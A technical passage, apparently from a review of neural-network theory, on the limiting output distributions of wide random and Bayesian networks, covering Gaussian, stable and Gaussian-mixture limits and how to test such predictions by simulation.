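The network's output is a Gaussian vector multiplied by √R, whereas a Student-t vector is a Gaussian vector divided by √R. The network's output therefore has exponential tails, while the tails of a Student-t distribution decay like a power. Pacelli and colleagues nevertheless describe the outputs at finite P/n as a Student-t process. The function (1 + tᵀKt/n)^(−n/2) does have the shape of a multivariate Student-t density, with n − P degrees of freedom if P < n, but t is the conjugate variable, and the density of the outputs is the function's Fourier transform. Bassetti and colleagues use the same label for linear networks with one hidden layer, although their own formula multiplies the Gaussian vector by √R.

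The two laws give similar predictions when P is not much larger than n. A Student-t process with n degrees of freedom multiplies the predictive variance of the Gaussian process by about (1 + αc)/(1 + α). Both this factor and R* equal 1 + α(c − 1) to first order in α, so both give the criterion c < 1. At P = n and c = 2, the Student-t factor is 1.5 and R* is 1.41.

### Numerical tests with one hidden layer

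Pacelli and colleagues trained erf networks to tell cars from planes in CIFAR-10 or handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST. They sampled from the posterior with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise, and averaged the test loss over 450 samples for each network. The loss rose with width when c was below 1 and fell when c was above 1, as the formula predicts.

Dividing the prior variance of the output weights by λ multiplies c by λ. The formula also predicts that, for large λ, the predictive variance then falls as 1/√λ while the mean stays the same. The test loss should therefore decrease at every width and stop depending on the width. Experiments with 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and 500 MNIST images tested both predictions. The theory applies only when the network can fit the training data exactly, so in general it does not cover P much larger than n.

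### Deeper networks

In a deep linear network, the scale is the product R₁R₂⋯R_L, with one factor for each hidden layer. At P = n and without noise, the most probable value of the product is c^(L/(L+1)), which is √c for one hidden layer and tends to c with depth. Each factor is the L-th root of the product, so it tends to 1. Pacelli and colleagues solved their equations for ReLU networks, found that the factors approach 1 by about 30 layers, and inferred that the unscaled kernel describes the limit. The linear case shows that this inference needs more support, because the product can stay away from 1 even when every factor tends to 1.

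Pacelli and colleagues extend the one-layer result to deep nonlinear networks layer by layer. They approximate q as Gaussian at every layer and neglect correlations between different units in the same layer. The scale of each layer then enters the next layer's activation function. For ReLU it factors out again, but for erf it changes the shape of the kernel.

The criterion c < 1 was tested on ReLU networks with P = 100 and P/n = 0.1. The finite networks did better than the infinite-width prediction only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers, the only cases with c < 1. The networks' weights have C_W = 1, so the kernel halves at every layer and c at least doubles. With C_W = 2, c would grow more slowly with depth, but it would still grow because the kernel becomes flat.

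Baglioni and colleagues make a different approximation, which they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz. In a linear network, the covariance of each layer given the previous one is exactly a Wishart matrix. They assume that in a nonlinear network, this covariance fluctuates around the nonlinear kernel with the same distribution. The outputs are then Gaussian with covariance R₁⋯R_L K, where K is the infinite-width output kernel and each R_ℓ has mean 1 and variance 2/n. For several outputs, the factors become matrices, as in linear networks, and the same idea extends to nonlinear convolutional networks.

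To test the assumption, they estimated the probabilities of large deviations of the product R₁⋯R_L in simulated networks with P = n and up to 500 inputs. The simulations clearly showed the predicted asymmetry between values above and below 1, and a Gaussian approximation for the product failed on both sides. With three and five hidden layers, large values were slightly less likely than predicted in erf networks, while deviations in both directions were more likely than predicted in ReLU networks. These errors have the same sign as those for a single input, where a linear layer adds 2/n to the variance of S, a ReLU layer adds 5/n, and a layer with a saturating function such as erf adds less than 2/n.

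The posterior predictions were more accurate than one might expect from these errors. On MNIST with erf networks of width 200, the theory explained 99.3% of the variation in training loss and 99.9% of the variation in test loss across depths and dataset sizes. Agreement was very good overall for depths up to about 10 and datasets of up to about 1,000 training examples, but discrepancies appeared when depth and dataset size were both large. Beyond five hidden layers, the posterior also became metastable, meaning a sampler can stay for a long time in a region that is not the most probable one.

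## Finding the limit when it is not Gaussian

The Gaussian limit relies on each unit's contribution having finite variance and on the conditional covariance S settling to a fixed matrix as the width grows. If the weights have infinite variance, the output usually tends to a stable law. If S stays random, as it does when depth grows in proportion to width, the output tends to a mixture of Gaussians. Characteristic functions give both limits with small changes to the Gaussian argument.

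### Stable laws and weights of infinite variance

A symmetric stable law with index α (0 < α ≤ 2) and scale c has characteristic function exp(−c^α|t|^α). It is a Gaussian with variance 2c² when α = 2, and a Cauchy distribution with density c/(π(c² + x²)) when α = 1. For α < 2, the probability of exceeding x decays like x^(−α), so the variance is infinite, and for α ≤ 1 the mean does not exist either. The sum of n independent copies, divided by n^(1/α), has characteristic function [exp(−c^α|t|^α/n)]^n = exp(−c^α|t|^α), which is the original one, so the law is stable under addition up to this rescaling.

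Take a network with one hidden layer, hidden values h_j and independent output weights v_j that are stable with index α and scale 1. Let f = n^(−1/α) Σ_j v_j h_j. The limit takes three lines:

- Averaging over v_j with h_j fixed gives exp(−|t|^α|h_j|^α/n).
- Averaging over h_j and multiplying the n factors gives φ(t) = [E exp(−|t|^α|h|^α/n)]^n ≈ [1 − |t|^α E|h|^α/n]^n.
- Since (1 + x/n)^n tends to e^x, φ(t) tends to exp(−|t|^α E|h|^α).

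The output therefore tends to a stable law with index α and scale (E|h|^α)^(1/α), provided that E|h|^α is finite.

Now give the example network Cauchy output weights and keep its hidden weights Gaussian, so that f = (1/n) Σ_j v_j √2 max(z_j, 0). The mean of √2 max(z, 0) is 1/√π, so f tends to a Cauchy variable with scale 0.564. The characteristic function at finite width is also explicit:

φ(t) = [1/2 + exp(t²/n²) Φ(−√2|t|/n)]^n,

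where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. At t = 1 it equals 0.588 for n = 10 and 0.571 for n = 100, and the limit is 0.569. Although f is an average of n independent terms, it doesn't settle to a constant, because the terms have no mean.

Individual units also keep their influence as the network widens. The number of units with |v_j|/n above 0.1 tends to a Poisson variable with mean 20/π, about 6.4. With Gaussian weights and a million units, the largest |v_j|/√n is only about 0.005. Neal suggested that units with large weights could represent hidden features of the data, which the Gaussian limit loses.

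The weights need not be exactly stable. *α-Stable Convergence of Heavy-Tailed Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) requires only that they are symmetric and that P(|v| > x) equals x^(−α) times a slowly varying function, such as a constant or a logarithm. If P(|v| > x) = 1/x for x ≥ 1, the limit is the Cauchy one with its scale multiplied by π/2. The biases must be exactly stable, because the network does not average them.

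The limit can be Gaussian even when the variance is infinite. If P(|v| > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1, the variance is infinite, but the variance restricted to |v| ≤ c grows only logarithmically in c. By the same theorem, the output still has a Gaussian limit if one divides the sum by √(n log n) instead of √n.

### Several inputs and deeper networks

At k inputs, each unit has a vector of values h = (h(x₁), …, h(x_k)), and the same three lines give the joint limit exp(−E|t·h|^α). For α = 2 the exponent is −tᵀKt, so only the matrix K = E hhᵀ matters. For α < 2, no matrix is enough. Write h = |h|s, where s is a point on the unit sphere. The exponent becomes

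−∫ |t·s|^α Γ(ds),

where Γ, the spectral measure, records how much of E|h|^α comes from units whose values point in each direction.

For two orthogonal inputs to the example network with Cauchy output weights, a unit is active at x₁ only, at x₂ only, at both or at neither, with probability 1/4 each. Units active at only one input give Γ point masses of 0.282 at (1, 0) and at (0, 1), and units active at both give it a mass of 0.443 spread evenly over the arc between those points. An extremely large output at x₁ almost always comes from a single unit, and half the time that unit is inactive at x₂. In the Gaussian limit, by contrast, the joint distribution depends only on the variances and the correlation of 1/π.

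Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extended the limit to deep networks whose widths grow together. Let the weights have scale c_w, before the factor n^(−1/α), and the biases scale c_b. For one input, the scales of the layers follow the recursion

c_(ℓ+1)^α = c_b^α + c_w^α E|σ(z)|^α,

where z is stable with scale c_ℓ. The recursion starts from c₁^α = c_b^α + c_w^α Σ_i |x_i|^α. With Cauchy weights and no biases, the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 have the same length, but their first-layer scales are c_w and √2 c_w.

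The proof has the same structure as Hanin's. Given the previous layer, each output has an exactly stable distribution, and its scale depends on the average of |σ(z_j)|^α over the units of that layer. Favaro and colleagues show that this average converges, using de Finetti's theorem and induction through the layers. Jung and colleagues fill in a missing step and allow a different α in each layer. Once the scale is fixed, the outputs are independent, as in the Gaussian case.

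Predictions are harder to compute than with a Gaussian process, because each layer needs a measure on a (k − 1)-dimensional sphere instead of a k × k matrix. Favaro and colleagues suggest representing this measure, Γ, by M sampled points, which takes on the order of M² operations per layer.

### Why ReLU needs a different scaling

The recursion needs E|σ(z)|^α to be finite, but a stable z has E|z|^α = ∞ when α < 2. Favaro and colleagues therefore assume that the activation function grows more slowly than linearly, which allows tanh but excludes ReLU. This restriction is weaker when the weights in the layer below have lighter tails. Jung and colleagues allow growth like |z|^β if β is less than α_(ℓ−1)/α_ℓ for every pair of successive layers. With Gaussian hidden weights and Cauchy output weights, this ratio is 2, so ReLU, which has β = 1, is allowed.

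With Cauchy weights in both layers, a ReLU unit contributes v max(w, 0), where v and w are independent Cauchy variables. Averaging over v leaves E exp(−s max(w, 0)), and for small s

1 − E exp(−s max(w, 0)) ≈ (s/π)(log(1/s) + 0.42).

The logarithm appears because max(w, 0) has an infinite mean. If s = |t|/n, then n times this quantity grows like log n, so the sum divided by n has no limit. If s = |t|/(n log n), the limit is |t|/π, so the sum divided by n log n tends to a Cauchy variable with scale 1/π. Convergence is slow. At t = 1, the exponent in the characteristic function is still 34% above its limit with a thousand units and 22% above it with a million.

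*Infinitely wide limits for deep Stable neural networks* (Bordino, Favaro and Fortini, 2023) treats all growth rates with a generalised central limit theorem, which determines the limit from the tail of a single unit's contribution. The table gives the paper's results for one hidden layer when every weight has index α < 2.

| Growth of the activation | Example | Divide the sum by | Index of the limit |
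|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than linear | tanh | n^(1/α) | α |
| Linear | ReLU | (n log n)^(1/α) | α |
| Like z^γ with γ > 1 | max(z, 0)², with γ = 2 | n^(γ/α) | α/γ |

With Gaussian weights, the factor is √n for all three examples, because a Gaussian has finite moments of every order. Bordino and colleagues extend the results to deep networks by widening the layers one after another, so the deep-network results do not cover ReLU layers that widen together.

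### A hidden layer of fixed width

For Gaussian output weights, Hanin's formula for the characteristic function, E exp(−½ tᵀSt), still applies when S stays random. So if S converges in distribution to a random matrix, the outputs converge to a Gaussian vector with that random covariance.

One way to keep S random is to widen only the last hidden layer. In the example network with two hidden layers, f = N√(R₁R₂), where R_ℓ is the average over layer ℓ. As n₂ grows with n₁ fixed, R₂ tends to 1, so f tends to N√R₁. This is the output of a network with one hidden layer of width n₁. If n₁ = 2, the limit is zero with probability 1/4 and has kurtosis 10.5.

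Asao, Sakamoto and Takagi (2022), in *Convergence of Neural Networks to Gaussian Mixture Distribution*, prove the general result for one output at one input, using exchangeability and characteristic functions. The limit is Gaussian only if the squares of two units' contributions to the output are uncorrelated. In the two-layer example, the covariance of these squares is 5/n₁. Asao and colleagues also simulated ReLU networks with three hidden layers and uniformly distributed weights. The covariance approached zero when the first two layers widened together, but not when only one of them did. With Gaussian weights, the covariance is (1 + 5/n₁)(1 + 5/n₂) − 1, which approaches zero only if both widths grow. If n₁ = 1, it tends to 5 as n₂ grows.

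If the narrow layer, with m units, is in the middle of the network, the usual kernel recursion holds up to that layer. An average over m independent Gaussian draws then replaces the expectation, and the recursion continues from the resulting random matrix. A severe bottleneck can lose information permanently. With one ReLU unit and no biases, the outputs at any two inputs that activate the unit have correlation 1 given the bottleneck. The ReLU kernel maps a correlation of 1 to 1, so later layers cannot separate these inputs.

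### Weights that share a random variance

S can also stay random when every hidden layer widens. In *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2022), each hidden unit j has its own random variance V_j, and the weights leaving the unit are √V_j times independent Gaussians. The limit depends on how the sum Σ_j V_j behaves as the layer widens. In general it converges to a constant a, which comes from many units with tiny variances, plus the sum of random values T₁, T₂, …, which are the variances of individual units that do not shrink. These values form a Poisson process, so the numbers of them in separate ranges are independent Poisson variables. The kernel recursion becomes

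K^(ℓ+1) = C_b + C_W (a E[σ(z)σ(z)ᵀ] + Σ_j T_j σ(z_j)σ(z_j)ᵀ),

where z and the z_j are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance K^(ℓ), and C_b stands for a matrix with that value in every entry. If V_j = 1/n, then a = 1, there are no T_j, and the usual kernel returns.

The limit can be Gaussian even when the weights are heavy-tailed. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, V_j is the square of a Weibull variable divided by n. The Weibull variable has a heavy tail but a finite second moment of 24, so the sum of the V_j tends to 24 by the law of large numbers and the limit is Gaussian. In the second, V_j = π²Y_j²/n², where Y_j is the absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable. Here a = 0 and the number of units with variance above ε tends to a Poisson variable with mean 2/√ε, so the limit is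 not Gaussian.

Suppose the example network has these half-Cauchy variances. Averaging over the Poisson process gives one output the limiting characteristic function exp(−√2|t|), which is that of a Cauchy distribution. A network with independent Cauchy weights has the same limit up to scale, so the two networks differ only in the joint distribution of two or more outputs. For two outputs, independent weights give exp(−c(|t₁| + |t₂|)), so the outputs are independent, while shared variances give exp(−√2 √(t₁² + t₂²)), so they are dependent. A unit with a large variance tends to have large weights to every output, so it can act as a feature that all of them use.

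*Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* also analyses the error from removing units and includes experiments on the MNIST and Fashion MNIST image datasets. The half-Cauchy case shows why such networks are easy to compress. Removing every unit with variance below 0.0004 leaves about 100 units at any large width. The removed variances sum to 0.04 on average, while the median total variance is about 14. With equal variances, by contrast, removing half of the units removes half of the total.

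### Posteriors when the limiting kernel is random

With a Gaussian-process prior, the labels have no effect on the kernel. With a random kernel, they do. Apollonio and colleagues identify the posterior limit for Gaussian observation noise of variance 1/2. Given K, the posterior is the usual one for a Gaussian process. The distribution of K itself also changes, because the probability of each K is multiplied by the likelihood of the labels under that K. For one output with labels y at d training inputs, this factor is proportional to

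det(I + 2K)^(−1/2) exp(−yᵀ(I + 2K)⁻¹y).

Suppose the half-Cauchy example network has one training input with label 10. The posterior mean of the output is about 9.9, because a label this large makes a large K likely. A Gaussian prior with variance 1 would give 6.7.

The theorem requires K to be invertible with probability 1. If a = 0 and there are only finitely many T_j, K's rank may be too low for it to be invertible. Apollonio and colleagues prove that K is invertible when the activation function has bounded slope and is not constant, the training inputs are linearly independent, and every layer has either a > 0 or infinitely many T_j. They simulated posteriors for three training inputs, and the distribution functions approached the predicted limit as the width increased to 32.

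They take their limits by widening the layers one after another. The order does not matter if the activation function is bounded, or if the number of T_j is finite in every hidden layer after the first. This result does not cover layers that are widened at the same time.

### Attention with finitely many heads

An attention layer replaces each vector in a sequence by a weighted average of value vectors, one per position. The softmax function turns scores into these weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Each score is the inner product of a query vector and a key vector of length d, divided by √d. As explained earlier, scores scaled this way remain random as d grows. Every coordinate of the output uses the same random weights, so the coordinates remain dependent however large d is.

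Suppose an attention layer has two positions with uncorrelated inputs, and its weights are scaled so that each entry of the queries, keys and values has variance 1. In the wide limit, the output at one position is Gaussian with random variance p² + (1 − p)², where p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) and Δ is Gaussian with variance 2. The limiting kurtosis is about 3.12, slightly above the Gaussian value of 3, and the difference remains as the layer widens.

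Practical networks run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel and combine their outputs. With H independent heads, the random variance becomes an average of H terms, and the excess kurtosis in the example falls to about 0.12/H. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that the limit is Gaussian when the number of heads grows along with the other dimensions. In its simulations with d = 1,000, the output of a single head was visibly non-Gaussian, and the output of 100 heads was close to Gaussian.

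Dividing the scores by d instead of √d, as Yang proposed, also gives a Gaussian limit, but it changes what the layer computes. If the query and key weights are independent, all the scores tend to zero and the layer averages over positions. Using the same weights for queries and keys avoids this. Even then, Hron and colleagues prove that no fixed set of attention weights can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer for every input kernel, whereas random scores with many heads can.

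### The characteristic functional of a random function

A characteristic function describes the outputs at a finite list of inputs. The characteristic functional describes the whole random function f. It replaces the list t by a smooth test function g:

Φ(g) = E exp(i ∫ f(x) g(x) dx).

As g concentrates at the points x₁, …, x_k with weights t₁, …, t_k, Φ(g) tends to the joint characteristic function of the process's values at those points. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, Φ(g) = exp(−½ ∫∫ g(x) K(x, y) g(y) dx dy).

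*Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (Parhi, Bohra and colleagues, 2025) computes Φ exactly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a random number of units. The random width simplifies the formula. If the number of units is Poisson with mean n and each independent contribution has characteristic function m, the sum has characteristic function exp(n(m − 1)), instead of the mⁿ for a fixed width n. In the example network, the random width raises the fourth cumulant from 15/n to 18/n.

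In their model, each unit computes v max(w·x − b, 0), where w is a unit vector. The pairs (w, b) form a Poisson process with rate λ, so the expected number of pairs in any region is λ times the region's size. The number of units whose kink crosses the unit ball is then a Poisson variable with mean 2λ times the surface area of the unit sphere, or 4πλ in two dimensions. The model has infinitely many units. To make their sum converge, Parhi and colleagues subtract a linear function and a constant from each unit so that its value and gradient are zero at the origin. Each unit then contributes only at points on the far side of its kink from the origin.

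The Radon transform gives the integral of a function over every hyperplane w·x = b. It is useful here because a ReLU unit is linear except at its kink, which is a hyperplane, so its Laplacian (the sum of its second derivatives) is zero away from the kink and infinite on it. Applying the Radon transform and a filter to the Laplacian turns the unit into a point mass at (w, b), with a mirror image at (−w, −b) because both describe the same hyperplane. A network therefore becomes a set of random points with heights v, and reversing the steps recovers the network. In one dimension, this means the network's second derivative has a spike of size v at each kink.

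Let G(w, b) be the integral of g times the corrected unit with v = 1. The Poisson formula gives

Φ(g) = exp(λ ∫∫ E[exp(iv G(w, b)) − 1] dw db),

where the expectation is over v. This formula is exact at any λ and for all inputs together, whereas the exact densities in terms of Meijer G-functions hold at one input. It doesn't directly give a density, however, and it covers only one hidden layer.

When v has mean zero and finite variance, the covariance of f(x) and f(y) is

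Cλ E[v²] (|x − y|³ − |x|³ − |y|³ + 3 x·y (|x| + |y|)),

with C = π^((n₀−1)/2)/(6 Γ((n₀+3)/2)), where Γ is now the Gamma function. The constant printed by Parhi and colleagues is too small by a factor of 2(2π)^(n₀−1). In one dimension, for instance, the characteristic functional gives f(x) the variance (2/3)λE[v²]|x|³, twice the printed value. If E[v²] = 1/λ, the covariance is the same at every λ, and only the shape of the distribution changes with the width.

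For the wide limit, let v be stable with index α and scale cλ^(−1/α), where α is above 1 and at most 2. Averaging over v turns the integrand into exp(−c^α|G|^α/λ) − 1, and λ times this tends to −c^α|G|^α. Therefore

Φ(g) → exp(−c^α ∫∫ |G(w, b)|^α dw db).

The limit is a Gaussian process when α = 2, because the exponent is then quadratic in g, and a non-Gaussian stable process when α < 2. In one dimension, the second derivative of the Gaussian process is white noise. Parhi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional examples with λ up to 1,000. The widest network looked like a smooth Gaussian process with Gaussian weights, but still looked piecewise linear with α = 1.25, because a few units with large weights dominated it.

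Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti proved stable limits for deep networks at finitely many inputs before the work of Parhi and colleagues, which they describe as the first rigorous study of non-Gaussian wide limits. Parhi and colleagues use the characteristic functional to add a limit for the random function as a whole, tested through its integrals against smooth functions. This convergence does not control maxima, because narrow spikes contribute almost nothing to these integrals.

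## Checking a predicted distribution by simulation

Untrained networks take little compute to simulate, so one can test a predicted output distribution by drawing many networks and comparing their outputs with the prediction. But the effects of finite width are small. At width n = 100, the example network has an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 15/n = 0.15 and a total variation distance from the Gaussian of 0.875/n, or about 0.009. One cannot distinguish this distribution from a Gaussian by simulating too few networks.

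### The procedure

1. Fix the architecture, the weight distribution and the inputs. Draw all the weights afresh for each of N networks and record the output f.
2. Compare the sample variance and kurtosis with the predicted values, in units of their standard errors.
3. Compare a histogram of the outputs with the predicted density, averaged over the same bins.
4. Repeat the analysis on N draws from an exact Gaussian, to measure the noise.
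5. Repeat everything at several widths. Plot the logarithm of the deviation against the logarithm of the width and fit a straight line, whose slope estimates the exponent in the rate.

If the output weights are Gaussian, it pays to record the conditional variance S of each network as well as f.

### How many networks are enough

The sample kurtosis of N Gaussian draws has a standard error of √(24/N). With 10,000 draws this is 0.049, so an excess kurtosis of 0.15 is about three standard errors from zero. The network's output has heavier tails than a Gaussian, which raises the standard error of its estimated kurtosis to about √(36/N), or 0.06. Because 0.15 is so close to the threshold of three Gaussian standard errors, only about half of such experiments would exceed it. Exceeding it almost every time takes about 32,000 networks. The excess kurtosis falls as 1/n, so the number of networks needed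 grows as n², and a width of 1,000 requires about a million.

Comparing histograms takes far more draws. The total variation distance over a set of bins is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and sampling noise makes it positive even for exact Gaussian draws. With B bins and N draws, its average for Gaussian draws is at most about √(B/(2πN)), which is 0.036 for 80 bins and 10,000 draws. The actual average is 0.028 for 80 bins of width 0.1 between −4 and 4. The example network at width 100 raises this average only to about 0.029, and the measured distance varies by about 0.003 from run to run, so 10,000 draws are too few to detect the true distance of 0.009. With 2²⁴ draws, about 17 million, the noise is below 0.001 and the distance is easy to detect.

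The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the sample's distribution function and the predicted one. With N draws, it rejects the prediction at the 5% level if the gap exceeds about 1.36/√N. *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) applied this test to simulated networks, with 10⁷ draws for single layers and 10,000 for deep networks, where each draw takes more computation. The paper prints the rejection rule with the inequality reversed. At 10,000 draws the threshold is 0.0136, four times the example network's gap of 0.0034 at width 100, so this network would usually pass. As the paper's appendix notes, failing to reject the Gaussian does not show that the distribution is Gaussian. After rescaling the sample to mean 0 and variance 1, the correct threshold is lower, about 0.9/√N.

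Recording S removes most of the noise from the estimate of the excess kurtosis, because κ₄ = 3 Var S depends only on the spread of S across networks and not on the randomness of the output weights. With 10,000 networks, the standard error falls from 0.06 to 0.002. Averaging the Gaussian densities with variances S also gives a smooth estimate of the output density, without bins. Using S alone doesn't test the code for the output layer, so it is worth checking f too.

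The table compares these tests at n = 100. The noise is a standard error or, for the two distances, the average distance obtained from exact Gaussian draws.

| Quantity | Deviation from Gaussian | Noise with 10,000 networks | Networks needed for a deviation of three times the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis, from f | 0.15 | 0.049 | 9,600 |
| Probability that f is within 0.742 of zero or more than 2.334 away | 0.009 | 0.005 | 29,000 |
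| Largest error in P(f ≤ a) | 0.0034 | 0.0087 | 570,000 |
| Total variation over 80 bins | 0.009 | up to 0.036 | up to 1.5 million |
| Excess kurtosis, from S | 0.15 | 0.002 | 20 |

### A density test at three depths

In *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, Nica and Ortmann simulated one output, at one input, of ReLU networks of width 100 with two, four and eight hidden layers. They drew 2²⁴ samples at each depth, enough to resolve the density. They then compared a histogram with bins of width 0.1 to the plain Gaussian and to the density that includes the He₄ correction.

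| Hidden layers | Excess kurtosis | Total variation distance between the two approximations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 0.084 |

The noise in such a histogram is about 0.0007, far below the distances in the last column, so the experiment can distinguish the approximations. The corrected density was closer to the simulation at all three depths. For two inputs, the comparison used joint densities from about two million draws per depth and excluded bins with fewer than 100 draws, where the relative error would exceed 10%.

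A density test can also catch a mistake in a formula. Celli plots the expansion with the He₈ term against a simulated network of width 1,000. The printed coefficient is too large and makes the expansion's density at zero about 4% too high, whereas the plain Gaussian's is 0.2% too low. With a million draws, the bin at zero has a relative error of 0.5%, small enough to detect the mistake.

### Fitting the rate

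A measured distance cannot be negative, so sampling noise always raises its average. For N draws from a standard Gaussian, the average W₁ distance to that Gaussian is about 1.29/√N. Once the true distance falls below this value, widening the network no longer reduces the measured distance.

The convergence tests in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs* show the effect. For each width, the paper draws 5,000 independent networks and measures the sliced W₁ distance between their outputs and the Gaussian limit. This distance projects the outputs onto every direction and averages the one-dimensional W₁ distances. The paper calculates the limit's variances by numerical integration, which adds no sampling noise. The fitted slopes were:

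| Architecture | Slope |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | −0.721 |
| Fully connected, deep | −0.916 |
| Residual, ReLU | −0.797 |
| Recurrent, five time steps, tanh | −0.579 |

The theoretical slope is −1 for fully connected networks, and the paper's theorem guarantees −1/2 for the recurrent one. With 5,000 draws the noise floor is about 0.018, and the example network's true distance falls to that level at a width of about 50. The paper gives a similar estimate, that noise dominates beyond a width of about 70. It predicts that the slope will flatten towards −1/2 there, but the noise floor is the same at every width because the number of draws is fixed, so the slope should tend to 0. If the measured distance were the sum of the true distance and the noise, the example network's slope would be −0.84 at width 10, −0.5 at width 50 and −0.2 at width 200.

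The fitted slopes therefore probably understate the true rates. They may also reflect how far each architecture starts above the floor more than its rate. The deep network has the steepest slope, plausibly because its distance from the Gaussian is larger and stays above the noise for longer. The recurrent network's slope is still steeper than −1/2, which suggests that its output converges faster than the theorem guarantees.

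Increasing the number of draws in proportion to the width can make sampling noise look like convergence. Giovagnini and colleagues simulated sigmoid networks with three hidden layers and Laplace-distributed weights after the first layer, at widths from 16 to 8,192. They drew 50n networks at width n, in six independent repetitions. For an output of variance 1, two samples of this size from the same Gaussian are about 0.26/√n apart in W₁, so noise alone produces a slope of −1/2 on a log-log plot of distance against width. Laplace weights are symmetric, so the true distance probably falls as 1/n and lies below the noise. Averaging over repetitions reduces the scatter in the measured distance but doesn't lower its expected value.

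The excess kurtosis has no such floor, because noise can push it in either direction. *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) reports that the fourth cumulant and the excess kurtosis fall as 1/n. For the example network, 10,000 values of S at each of widths 25, 50, 100 and 200 would determine the exponent to within about 0.01. In deep networks, the widths must also be much larger than the depth. With eight hidden layers, the exact kurtosis formula gives an exponent of about −1.3 between widths 25 and 200, although it approaches −1 as the width grows.

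### Common mistakes

**Pooling the outputs of one network.** With Gaussian weights, the output units of one network are independent Gaussians with the same variance S. At width 10, a sample of 10,000 of them therefore has an excess kurtosis of 0 ± 0.05, although the true value is 1.5. The same happens with the pre-activations of any one hidden layer. One can detect the mistake by comparing the sample variance across networks, because it estimates S and varies by much more than sampling error.

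Pooling outputs across networks is harmless if there are many networks. With M networks and many outputs from each, the pooled excess kurtosis averages about (1 − 1/M) × 15/n, but its standard error depends mainly on M. At width 100, ten networks with 10,000 outputs each give a standard error of about 0.07, but treating the 100,000 outputs as independent would give 0.02.

At finite width n, the covariance of the outputs can differ from the limiting kernel K by order 1/n, the same order as the non-Gaussian correction. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and two orthogonal inputs of unit length, the limiting covariance between the outputs is 0.494. At width 100 the covariance is about 0.491, a difference of ten standard errors with 2²⁴ draws. A 1% error in the variance also adds about 0.0024 to the total variation distance. The right comparison is therefore with the finite-width covariance,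 computed from the recursion of Nica and Ortmann or estimated from the sample.

The length of the input also changes the variance. In the tests of *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks*, the distance from a standard Gaussian changed differently across the layers for different images, but these differences largely disappeared once each image was normalised separately.

The sample kurtosis of N draws never exceeds N, so a simulation gives a finite estimate even if the true kurtosis is infinite. The estimate can also be unreliable for deep networks, whose kurtosis is finite but large. Nica and Ortmann estimated fourth cumulants from 2¹⁵ ReLU networks of width 64, with up to 32 hidden layers. At 32 layers the true kurtosis is 33, and the estimate would have a standard error of 46% even if S were known exactly for each network. At L = n, the log-normal limit implies that about four networks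 in a million account for half of the kurtosis. A sample much smaller than 250,000 networks will usually contain none of them, which makes both the estimated kurtosis and its estimated standard error too small.

For a deep ReLU network at one input, log S is a better quantity to test. At n = 100 and L = 20, 10,000 networks give its mean and variance to within about 0.015. Cauchy output weights have no variance, so for networks that use them one can estimate the characteristic function by averaging cos(tf) over the draws. At t = 1 the predicted value is 0.588 for width 10 and 0.569 in the infinite-width limit. With 10,000 networks the standard error is 0.006, which is small enough to distinguish these two values but not to distinguish width 100 from the limit.

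Depth is easy to miscount when checking a prediction by simulation, because papers number layers differently. Yaida's "depth 2" networks have one hidden layer and his "depth 3" networks have two. Nica and Ortmann number the layers from zero, so their layer ℓ has ℓ hidden layers before it. Yaida checked his theory on an image of a handwritten digit, with 10⁶ draws of the weights at each width. The theory matched the simulated outputs down to widths of about 10 for linear networks and 30 for ReLU, but only down to about 100 for the activation function z² with two hidden layers.

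At width 100, a ReLU network with four hidden layers has an excess kurtosis of 0.65, while one with four weight matrices, and so three hidden layers, has 0.47. The case with no hidden layers can be used to check whether depth in a formula means the number of hidden layers or the number of weight matrices. With no hidden layers, the output is a weighted sum of Gaussian weights, so the predicted kurtosis must be exactly 3, which is an excess kurtosis of 0.
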